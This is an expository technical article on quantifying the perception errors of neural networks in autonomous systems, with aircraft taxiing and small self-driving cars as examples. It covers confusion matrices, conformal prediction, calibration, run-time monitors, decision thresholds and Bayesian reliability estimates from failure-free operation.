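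The wider uncertainty in fog is useful as an alarm, but it is not a measured error rate. With the covariance function used here, the posterior standard deviation can never exceed the one assumed at the start. In the small example, an image with no resemblance to the training image gets a predicted error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The model therefore still gives a probability of about 95% that the network is less than 1 m off, although nothing is known about how the network behaves on such images. The coverage figures of 68% and 91% also come only from the familiar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues therefore treated an abnormal increase in uncertainty as a sign that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted.

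The alarm can also miss unfamiliar scenes. It compares images using the network's own features, so if the network computes similar features for an unfamiliar scene and a very different familiar one, the Gaussian process will treat both as familiar.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table

A simpler approach ignores the individual image and asks how often the network mistakes one state for another. The answer is a confusion matrix, a table that developers already use to evaluate classifiers. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the error probabilities for their model of Boeing's taxiing system from such a table, based on 11,108 labelled images. They divided positions into five bands and headings into three, with "straight" meaning within about 12 degrees of the centreline's direction. These are the results for heading:

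| True heading | Network's estimate: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the observation model. For an aircraft that is heading straight, the probabilities are 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675 for "straight", 0.304 for "left" and 0.021 for "right". The errors are far from symmetrical, which a model that assumed errors averaging zero would not represent. The network recognises a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52% of the time. The researchers thought this might be due to the camera's position.

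At each step of the Markov chain, the program draws an estimated position and an estimated heading from the rows for the true state, looks up what the controller does with them, and moves the aircraft. For an aircraft in the central band and heading straight, combining the two rows with the controller's rules gives a probability of 0.61 of continuing straight, 0.27 of steering right and 0.12 of steering left. The network's mistakes therefore push the aircraft out of this ideal state in 39% of steps, and what matters then is how often it recovers.

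Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the resulting risks as curves and printed the code of their model. Working through that code gives these probabilities of leaving the taxiway, starting on the centreline and heading straight:

| Moves | Network alone | With run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |
| 29 | about 21% | about 14% |

The run-time check in the last column looks for activity patterns inside the network that were associated with large errors on a separate set of images. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The network gets the heading right on 76% of the images that pass, up from 70% without the check, and this improvement lowers the risk for the whole aircraft.

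In the model, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. That figure, like every other number in the model, depends on the assumption that readings are independent given the state. A second picture taken in the same bad light will probably fail too, so the real system could fail ten times in a row far more often. The chain also draws the position and heading errors separately, although a bad image could easily cause both. The researchers did this to keep the model simple and noted that a joint table would be more precise.

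### Separating bright from dark

Much of the 30% error rate in the pooled table seems to come from dark images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the network was correct in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In the dark images, it was correct in 499 and reported a left heading in 621.

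Watson and colleagues built a separate table and Markov chain for each lighting condition. A scenario is a period of 20 steps in one condition, and an error means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. For each scenario, they computed the risk of an error from every starting state and the probability of ending in each state without one. They could then combine scenarios without building one large model for the whole journey. The risk over two scenarios is the risk in the first plus the risk in the second from each possible starting state, weighted by the probability that the aircraft reaches that state without an error.

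The following results allow the worst starting distribution in which the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of being in the central band and heading straight:

| Two scenarios of 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled table throughout | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright journey and a little over half what it should be for a dark one. Pooling treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next. Splitting the data is partly a way to put correlation back into the model, since an aircraft in the dark now will usually still be in the dark at the next step. The approach also works with conditions other than light. For a model race car with a laser sensor, the risk was at most 6.9% over four right-hand bends and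 at most 33.8% over four left-hand ones.

Engineers often don't know the order in which conditions will occur. For such cases, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions such that, from anywhere in the set, each scenario has a risk of at most ε and an aircraft that survives it is back in the set. The risk over k scenarios in any order is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With any mixture of bright and dark conditions, they proved this for ε = 0.306, which limits the risk to 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. The limit is correct but loose, and they caution against relying on the absolute numbers from such simplified models. Someone also has to name the conditions in advance and collect labelled images for each, so the method has no table for a condition nobody anticipated, such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

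### Intervals instead of single numbers

The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the confusion matrix gives that mistake a probability of zero. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability in at least 95% of repeated samples, would run from 0 to about 0.18%. Putting such an interval in every cell of the matrix would make the model one of the uncertain Markov models mentioned earlier, which give a best and a worst result.

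One error would remain even with more data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. The chance of detection depends on the distance, but the model divides distances into bins and needs a single probability for each. In the paper's synthetic test, the chance was 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. Using 50% for the whole bin would overstate the chance of detection at 40 m, however precisely that figure was measured.

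Their method widens the intervals in two stages. It first computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, at a confidence level high enough that the intervals are likely to be all correct at once. For 95% overall confidence with 100 bins, each interval needs 99.95%. The method then fits a smooth curve of detection probability against distance to all the data and extends both ends of each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the system's true safety probability with the chosen confidence, provided the true detection probability varies within each bin no more than the fitted curve does.

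They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. The perception data came from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 labelled images. Another 500 runs tested the complete braking system from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The range from the full method contained the observed safety probability for every bin width they tried. The range from an older method that uses single estimates never contained it, and Clopper–Pearson intervals without the second stage contained it only for narrow bins.

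This is some of the best evidence in the field, because it compares the model's prediction with what happened to the whole system. However, it tests only one manoeuvre, in the same simulator that supplied the data. The ranges also became very wide for large bins, and a range that covers most of the possible answers is likely to contain the right one. Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume independent trials, but the 181,000 images come from only 500 approaches, about 360 images each, and neighbouring images in an approach are almost identical. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than 181,000, and the intervals should be wider.

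*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses similar intervals and adds a Bayesian test of whether they still apply in a new environment. For each state, the test starts from a uniform prior over possible rows of error probabilities and updates it with counts from the new environment. The confidence for that state is the fraction of rows drawn from the posterior that fit inside the old intervals. The researchers tried the test on a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four datasets from the original environment, the median confidence across states was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a bias added to the estimates, it was 0.0000 every time.

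The separation is clear, but those biases were large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to between 50% and 2.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the old model still covered them. They used the median confidence across states because some states had too little data, but a median can stay high even when nearly half of the states have changed. Their formal guarantee applies to a stricter version that uses the lowest confidence of any state.

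The same experiments show that a guaranteed figure can depend heavily on the grid. The model checker could guarantee only a 3.6% chance of success with squares one unit wide, but 99.98% with squares half as wide. The agent was the same in both cases, so a low guarantee may reflect a coarse model more than a dangerous system.

### Weighting errors by how often they matter

All these tables describe errors for a given state or condition. To get a failure probability for the component as a whole, engineers also need the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Yi Dong and colleagues made this the centre of their method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, published in 2023. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong within each cell, and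 add up the results weighted by the profile:

probability of an error on a random input = Σ (share of inputs in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of images are clear, 9% overcast and 1% foggy, and that the network's error rates on them are 0.1%, 1% and 20% respectively. The overall error rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the 1% of images with fog. If the test set had equal numbers of all three kinds and the engineers counted errors without weighting them, they would get an error rate of about 7%. If the test set had no foggy images, they would get less than 0.2%.

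The method's cells are much smaller than weather categories, and are meant to be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. Engineers can then look for errors near a labelled example without labelling each variation by hand. For images there are too many cells to examine them all, so in practice the method has to sample cells and estimate the profile from a compressed description of the image, which limits the estimate's accuracy. Even a perfect profile gives only the component's error rate, and engineers still have to work out how many of those errors endanger the aircraft.

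### Combining several monitors

A proof that a system is safe usually rests on several assumptions, for example that the network's error stays below 1 m and that the brakes work as modelled. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving each assumption its own monitor, which outputs a probability that the assumption currently holds. Developers calibrate each monitor so that when it outputs 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. A formula then combines these outputs into a confidence that the proof applies.

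The right formula depends on how the assumptions are related. If two monitors give probabilities of 90% and 95% and the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 85% (if the failures never coincide) to 90% (if they coincide as often as possible). This range widens as monitors are added. For ten monitors that each give 95%, multiplication yields 60%, but the true value could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Calibrating each monitor separately does not narrow the range, because one monitor's calibration data contain no information about when the others fail. Fog, for example, could easily affect several monitors at once.

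In the paper's two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones. They output confidence that the proof's assumptions hold, which is not quite the same as confidence in safety. A system can stay safe after an assumption fails, so low confidence may be a false alarm. High confidence is reassuring only if the proof lists every assumption that matters.

### Conformal prediction

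Conformal prediction attaches a range to each of the network's estimates without modelling the errors. Engineers set aside, say, 999 labelled images that were not used in training and sort the network's errors on them by size. For 95% coverage, they take the 950th smallest error. If it is 1.2 m, they add a margin of 1.2 m on both sides of every future estimate. The range then contains the true position with probability at least 95%.

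The method works for any network because a less accurate one gets a wider margin. It needs only the network's outputs and does not assume that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Its one condition is that the new image and the 999 old ones are interchangeable (formally, "exchangeable"), as they are when all are random draws from the same source.

The guarantee is an average over images. If one image in six is foggy, coverage of 99% on clear images and 75% on foggy ones averages 95%, which overstates the coverage a pilot gets in fog. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular reading. If the network puts the aircraft 0.5 m from the centreline, the range of 1.2 m either side lies entirely within the 2 m band, but it doesn't follow that the aircraft is in the band with 95% probability. Of the aircraft in the Boeing data that were in the far right band, the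 network placed 24% in the central band, so an estimate in the central band can be weak evidence that the aircraft is there. Nor is the guarantee for a whole journey, in which a hundred ranges might all have to be right.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) again uses a Markov model to cover the whole journey. At each step, conformal prediction produces a set of possible states, and a shield limits the controller's actions based on that set. To calculate the risk of the whole system, the method estimates how often each set appears in each true state. These estimates form another confusion matrix, with sets of states as its columns. An aircraft with 15 possible states has 32,768 possible sets. Most will never occur, but the available data is divided among those that do.

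*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) combines a shield with intervals for the perception errors. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov model with hidden states and a choice of actions.) The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with probability at least β under every error model within the intervals. If an acceptable action keeps the system in a safe region for one step with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This bound holds with confidence λ, which depends on the data used to compute the intervals.

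With β and γ both at 99.5%, the guarantee is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. According to the paper, the guarantee can become useless on long runs even when the system is very safe in practice. As with the mission-wide limits on risk, this happens because the formula multiplies worst cases, as though every step were as dangerous as the worst one.

### What the methods need

The methods differ a good deal in the access and data they require:

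| Method | Looks inside the network? | What the data must represent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Yes, for its features | Conditions like those in its training samples | A distribution for the error on each image |
| Confusion matrix | No, except for the run-time check | Real use, state by state | Average error rates for each state |
| Scenario split | No | Real use within each named condition | Error rates for each state and condition |
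| Interval model | No | Real use, with independent samples | A range for the risk of the whole system |
| Cells and operational profile | Not necessarily | Errors in each cell and the frequency of the cells | An error rate for the component |
| Combined monitors | Depends on the monitor | Real use, including joint failures | Confidence that a proof applies |
| Conformal prediction | No | Cases interchangeable with future ones | A range with average coverage |

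For a filter that follows the aircraft along the runway, the confusion matrix is the easiest to use, because its rows already have the form P(yₖ | xₖ). The Gaussian process can flag a particular image as unusual, which the tables cannot do. The filter could therefore use the confusion matrix and stop relying on it when the Gaussian process flags an image.

Every method in the table needs ground-truth labels at some stage. Simulators provide them automatically, and Asaadi and colleagues and Cleaveland and colleagues both relied on simulators. On a real runway, someone has to measure the aircraft's position independently for thousands of images, in fog and at dusk as well as at noon. Rare conditions are the hardest to cover, and the network often performs worst in them.

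## How well did the method work on a taxiing aircraft?

In 2020 Asaadi and colleagues used labelled images from a flight simulator to build a model of the whole taxiing system. They tested how well it could determine whether the aircraft was within 2 m of the centreline. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the work, and an industrial partner supplied the taxiing system.

### The model

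The neural network estimates both the cross-track error and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). A proportional-integral-derivative controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft. It sums three corrections, based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network with these variables at each time step:

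| Variable | Known while taxiing? | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error | No | Nine intervals, with boundaries at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side and at the pavement edges |
| Network's estimate of cross-track error | Yes | Six intervals, with boundaries at 0, at 1 and 2 m on each side and at the pavement edges |
| Network's estimate of heading error | Yes | Three intervals: −20° to −3°, −3° to 3°, 3° to 20° |
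| Flag for an unusual image | Yes | Yes or no |
| Camera image | Yes | Pixel values |

The nine intervals stop at the edges of the pavement, so the model has no state for an aircraft that has left the runway and cannot give the probability of a runway excursion. The published results are for the 2 m band and a narrower 1.43 m band.

The aircraft's next true position depends on its current one, because of inertia, and on the network's two current estimates, because the controller uses them to steer. These three inputs have 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations, each with nine probabilities for the next position, for a total of 1,458 probabilities.

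The researchers fitted these probabilities to simulated runs by taking each one's most probable value under the posterior. With the usual uniform prior, that value is the observed frequency. If 100 recorded steps from some situation include no move to a particular interval, the fitted probability of that move is zero, whereas the posterior mean is 1/109, or about 0.9%. So a uniform prior prevents false certainty only if engineers also average over the posterior.

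The current image and the flag affect the estimate of the current position. If the flag marks an image as unusual, the model should not treat that image as good evidence of the aircraft's position. The researchers added the flag because they had found in a 2019 study that the network handled such images badly.

The model estimates the aircraft's position from an image using 280 decision trees in place of the 2019 Gaussian process, which was too slow for images. Each tree sorts images into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each final group contains at least ten training images with known positions, and the mix of positions in a group gives a probability for each interval. The model combines the probabilities from all the trees.

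The trees give the probability of each position for a given image, whereas the observation models described so far give the probability of a reading for each position. To combine the trees' output with a prediction from the previous step, engineers must divide the output by how common each position was in the trees' training data. Suppose 80% of the training images came from inside the 2 m band, and the trees give 80% for a new image because it contains no information about position. If the prediction is also 80%, the correct result is 80%. Multiplying without that division would give 94%, so a useless image would increase confidence. The paper does not give the formula the researchers used for this step.

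### The results

In the simulated runs, the aircraft taxied at constant speed on several runways, in clear and overcast weather, between 7:30 am and 2 pm. Some centrelines were partly obscured. About 37,000 images were used to build the model.

In the one case the paper shows in detail, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centreline, and the true position was in the interval the model rated most likely. The model also made a forecast for the next two seconds.

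For the main test, the researchers turned the probabilities into yes-or-no answers about whether the aircraft was outside the band, meaning 2 m or more from the centreline. The model's answer was "outside" if it gave this a probability of at least 30%. The original system's answer was "outside" if the network's estimate was 2 m or more. Sensitivity is the share of moments inside the band that a method classes as inside. Specificity is the share of moments outside the band that it classes as outside, so a method with low specificity often fails to detect that the aircraft is too far from the centreline.

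| Network trained in | Tested in | Sensitivity: system | Sensitivity: model | Specificity: system | Specificity: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
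| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Another test of the second network, in clear weather at 7:30 am, has entries marked "not applicable", presumably because the aircraft never left the band.

Under cloud at 12:15 pm, the second network placed the aircraft inside the band in 99% of the moments when it was outside, which is little better than always answering "inside". The model detected 99% of those moments, but it raised a false alarm in 20% of the moments when the aircraft was inside. The result at 11:45 am is more surprising, because a network trained on clear mornings still missed 80% of the exceedances on a clear morning. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the network's estimates may be biased in these conditions.

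### Where the improvement came from

The model's alarm rule was more cautious than the network's. A 30% chance that the aircraft was outside the 2 m limit was enough for the model to raise an alarm, but the network's estimate had to reach the full 2 m. Lowering the network's limit to, say, 1.5 m would have caught more exceedances but caused more false alarms. The difference in caution can't explain the first three rows, though, where the model was better on both measures.

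The decision trees are a more likely explanation. They are a second learned estimator, trained on images labelled with true positions, and two estimators can do better than one without any Bayesian updating. A simple test would be to ignore all the probabilities and check how often the trees' single most likely position was on the correct side of the 2 m line. The paper reports no such test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the probabilistic model.

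The trees may also have had better data. The researchers built their models from the networks' training conditions, but the paper does not make clear whether each model used only its own network's conditions. If the data for the trees included overcast afternoons, the trees had an advantage at 12:15 pm over a network trained only in clear weather.

The perfect scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of test cases. If the aircraft was outside the band in 20 independent moments and the model detected all of them, the true specificity could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. With 300 moments, the lower limit would be 99%. Images from a single run are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent cases than there are images.

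All the published figures also come from one simulator. Simulated images may lack the glare, vibration and dirt of a real camera, and the trees may have learned details of how the simulator draws a runway. DARPA (2020) reported that researchers in the same programme had tested their tools on centreline tracking with a small aircraft as well as a simulator, but gave no error rates.

Engineers can test more thoroughly than this, even in a simulator, by searching for failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did so for an experimental Boeing system. They generated runway scenarios with a program, looked for those where the aircraft failed to follow the centreline, and retrained the network using what they found. This removed several kinds of failure. Engineers could similarly search for scenes where the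 probabilistic model is confident but wrong.

Asaadi and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" about their results and said their validation was not exhaustive. They had trouble getting enough useful data and left checking the model's software for later. They argued that the model is much simpler than the neural network, so people can inspect it and perhaps verify it formally. They also argued that its estimates are more cautious in unfamiliar situations, because it spreads probability over several positions when the network would give a single wrong one.

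They also objected to treating the table as a comparison of the model with the neural network, since the model describes the whole system over time and the network is only one component. But the original system's answers in the table come directly from the network's position estimates, so in practice the table compares two ways of judging position. The test doesn't cover the two-second forecasts, which are the main reason for modelling the system over time.

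### Checking whether the probabilities are right

We can't judge from the table whether the 95% figure is accurate. A model could give a 31% probability of being outside the band whenever the aircraft is outside, and 29% whenever it is inside. With a threshold of 30%, it would score a perfect 1 in every row, although its probabilities would be badly calibrated. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove more generally that bad calibration does no harm at a given threshold if correcting it would not change any decisions.

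Engineers usually test calibration with a reliability diagram, which compares the stated probabilities with what happened. They group moments with similar stated probabilities, such as those between 90% and 100%, and plot each group's average stated probability against the share of moments in which the aircraft was inside the band. If the average is 95% and the aircraft was inside 95% of the time, the point lies on the diagonal. If it was inside only 85% of the time, the model is overconfident. The taxiing researchers had the stated probabilities and true positions needed to draw this diagram, but the paper doesn't include one.

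The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. If half of the moments have a gap of 10 percentage points and the other half a gap of 2, the error is 6 points. This number can change with the choice of groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) sets the groups from the data, by sorting the cases by stated probability and merging neighbouring groups whenever a higher stated probability goes with a lower observed frequency. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also recommends fixed rules of this kind over hand-picked groups.

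Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the expected calibration error is often impossible to estimate reliably when forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1. They propose looking at ranges of forecasts, because most decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. For each range, they average the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast over all cases, counting cases outside the range as zero. The largest average, ignoring its sign, is the "cutoff calibration error". If it is small, adjusting the probabilities without changing their order can't improve decisions by much at any threshold.

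A model can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning. *Calibeating* (2022) imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps you decide when to take an umbrella. In the same way, if an aircraft is inside the band 95% of the time, a model that always answers 95% is calibrated but can't show when the aircraft is more likely to be outside it.

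A proper scoring rule measures calibration and usefulness together. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. It gives the first rain forecaster 0 and the second 0.25. "Proper" means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For an event with true probability p and a forecast of q, the expected Brier score is

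p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the unavoidable randomness, and the term (q − p)² is smallest when q = p.

Scores can also reveal errors that cancel out in a reliability diagram. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of safety on both clear and shadowed stretches of runway, which are equally common, but the true figures are 98% and 82%. The model is calibrated on average but overconfident on the shadowed stretches, where the aircraft is in more danger. This adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the Brier score, an amount Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss. Recalibration can't remove it, because the model gives the same number in both situations.

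A figure like 95% is fairly easy to check. With 100 independent moments, the observed share would typically be within about two percentage points of the true share, which is close enough to tell 95% from 85%. Small risks are much harder to check. It took 4,602 demands without a failure to support 99% confidence in a risk below one in 1,000. If a model gives a risk of one in a million, engineers need about three million independent trials without a failure to be even 95% confident that the true risk is no higher.

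Scoring rules don't solve this problem. If the true risk is 0.001 and a model gives 0.002, the expected Brier score worsens by only one millionth. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) studies whether scores can distinguish between forecasts of an event with probability 0.001, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It recommends working out, before looking at any results, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between the forecasts. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) concludes that scoring rules are not enough for extreme events and develops separate calibration checks.

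### Newer tests on camera-guided cars

Later researchers have measured calibration on small physical cars. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a system would be safe some time later. One of their test systems was a Donkey Car, a small self-driving car that counted as safe while it stayed in the right-hand lane. The simplest network's expected calibration error was 6.6 percentage points for predictions 30 frames ahead and 28 points for 90 frames ahead. Recalibration on separate data reduced these errors to 2.9 and 7.5 points.

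The future was still hard to predict, even with better calibration. When the same network had to give a yes-or-no answer for 90 frames ahead, it classed 43% of the unsafe cases as safe. The researchers conclude that a probability is a better output than a yes-or-no label for such uncertain systems. They also note that the data take a lot of work to gather. Labelling more than 10,000 Donkey Car images took someone five to ten hours, and the method needs many examples of unsafe behaviour, which would be hard to collect with a real aircraft.

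In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a Donkey Car under faults absent from its training data. The car drove on an indoor track about 20 m long, and an overhead camera measured its cross-track error. As in the taxiing study, the car counted as unsafe when this error exceeded a limit.

Their method lowers confidence when an image looks unusual. A second network compresses each image and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The method then divides the log-odds of the safety prediction by a number called the temperature, which rises with the reconstruction error. At a temperature of 2, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%. The method also averages predictions over slightly altered copies of each image. These are the expected calibration errors, in percentage points:

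| Condition | No calibration | Best existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 36.5 | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Blur | 22.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 25.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Processing delays | 25.9 | 18.1 | 12.7 |
| Average | 27.4 | 18.4 | 11.6 |

The reconstruction error also helped with the steering faults, even though these don't affect the camera directly, because a badly steered car soon ends up where the view is unusual. A separate score for steering and movement problems did not significantly change the average calibration error.

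This supports the idea behind the taxiing model's flag for unusual images, but the remaining errors are large, averaging about 12 percentage points even in normal conditions. In darkness, the original network could barely tell safe cases from unsafe ones 50 frames ahead, and recalibration can't restore information missing from the image. If the taxiing model had errors of this size, the true probability could easily be 83% when it reported 95%.

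### When to continue, slow down or stop

Asaadi and colleagues turned their probabilities into three commands: continue, slow down and stop. To choose between them, they used thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side of the runway. Their main rule was that the assurance claim fails when the probability of being 2 m or more from the centreline reaches 30%.

Decision theory gives a way to interpret that number. Suppose a needless stop costs S, a missed exceedance costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of an exceedance is p, continuing has an expected cost of p × M and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. Stopping is therefore better when

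p > S / (S + M)

A threshold of 0.3 implies that M/S = 0.7/0.3, so a missed exceedance counts about 2.3 times as much as a needless stop.

The researchers chose the threshold using their industrial partner's engineering judgement and conservative assumptions about the aircraft's behaviour, rather than deriving it this way. They wanted to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. A ratio of 2.3 would be reckless if the failure were leaving the runway, but an aircraft slightly more than 2 m from the centreline is still on the pavement and can usually recover. If leaving the runway were 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the aircraft should stop when the probability of leaving it reaches about 0.01%. Engineers would then depend on very small stated probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

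Under cloud at 12:15 pm, the model missed almost no exceedances but gave false alarms 20% of the time the aircraft was inside the band. With the same cost ratio of 2.3, it beats the original system only if the aircraft is outside the band more than about 8% of the time. At 11:45 am, the break-even point is about 1.4%.

False alarms accumulate over a run, as violations do. At a rate of 2% per decision, 100 independent decisions bring an 87% chance of at least one needless stop. The chance is lower if the alarms cluster. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore make an aircraft impractical to operate.

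Slowing down reduces the harm from a wrong decision. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that a slower aircraft needs less distance to stop and gives the network more time to improve its estimate. Suppose the penalty is 30 for a needless stop, 70 for a missed exceedance, and, for slowing down, 8 if the aircraft is inside the band and 28 if it is outside. The aircraft should then continue if the probability that it is outside the band is below 16%, slow down between 16% and 44%, and stop above 44%. If slowing down were not an option, it should stop above 30%.

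If probability is spread evenly over the nine intervals because there is no information about the aircraft's position, the assurance measure is 78% and the probability of an exceedance is 22%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the main rule would let the aircraft continue even though its position was unknown. Engineers therefore need a separate response to unfamiliar images. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) present a later version of the display, which has a separate indicator for unusual images next to the probability of an exceedance. Their examples include an obscured centreline, shadows and a runway intersection with no centreline.

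### Monitors and assurance measures

A run-time monitor checks whether a property holds, for example by testing whether the measured position is inside the band, whereas an assurance measure expresses confidence that the property holds. Asaadi and colleagues see their measure as a kind of monitor that can also combine several sources of information, including other monitors, and forecast what will happen next.

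Cofer describes a design by the aerospace company Collins for the same taxiing task that relies on separate monitors. One estimates the cross-track error from GPS, another uses conventional software to find the centreline in the camera image, and a third uses acceleration measurements when the other two are unavailable. The system continually selects the monitor with the most confident estimate. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both meet those specifications.

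This design also relies on prediction, since its commands depend partly on where the aircraft would stop. Its main advantage over the taxiing model is that GPS and acceleration measurements don't depend on the camera. The decision trees use the same images as the neural network, so fog or a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once. Engineers could add a GPS estimate to the Bayesian model as another observed variable, but they would need to know how often GPS and the camera are wrong at the same time.

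## How much does a record of safe operation show?

Filtering estimates where an aircraft is now. A regulator deciding whether to approve a whole fleet needs to know the probability of failure. The basic evidence for that probability is a count of operations and failures.

### The Beta-binomial update

Write p for the unknown failure probability. Suppose the trials are independent and identically distributed, so they don't influence one another and each fails with probability p. The probability of k failures in n trials is then proportional to

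pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The prior has to be a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Engineers usually choose a Beta distribution, which has a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The assessor picks the positive numbers a and b. If both are 1, the density is flat, which gives the uniform prior. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents:

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The posterior is another Beta distribution, found by adding the number of failures, k, to a and the number of successes, n − k, to b. Its mean is (a + k) / (a + b + n). The numbers a and b act like counts from earlier trials, so a uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. Denney and Pai used this rule for their neural-network safeguard, whose mean failure probability after tests and service is 12/42, or about 0.286.

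With a uniform prior and no failures in n trials, the probability that p is below some limit u is

P(p < u) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹

Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ 3/u. For a limit of one in a million, n is about 3 million trials, as given earlier. A single failure in those trials would reduce the confidence from 95% to about 80%. Restoring it to 95% would require extending the total to about 4.7 million trials with no more failures.

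The same posterior gives the chance that the next m trials will also be free of failures:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n trials without a failure, the probability of getting through another n without one is almost exactly one half. So after 3 million clean trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below one in a million, even though there is about a 50% chance of a failure in the next 3 million trials. Both can be true because the posterior mean of the failure probability is about one in 3 million. A fleet usually goes through far more trials in service than in testing, and the chance of getting through 30 million further trials without a failure is only about 9%.

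### The limits argued in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same even odds for software that runs continuously. They considered requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours of running without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to put the median time to failure at a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, by their estimate, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

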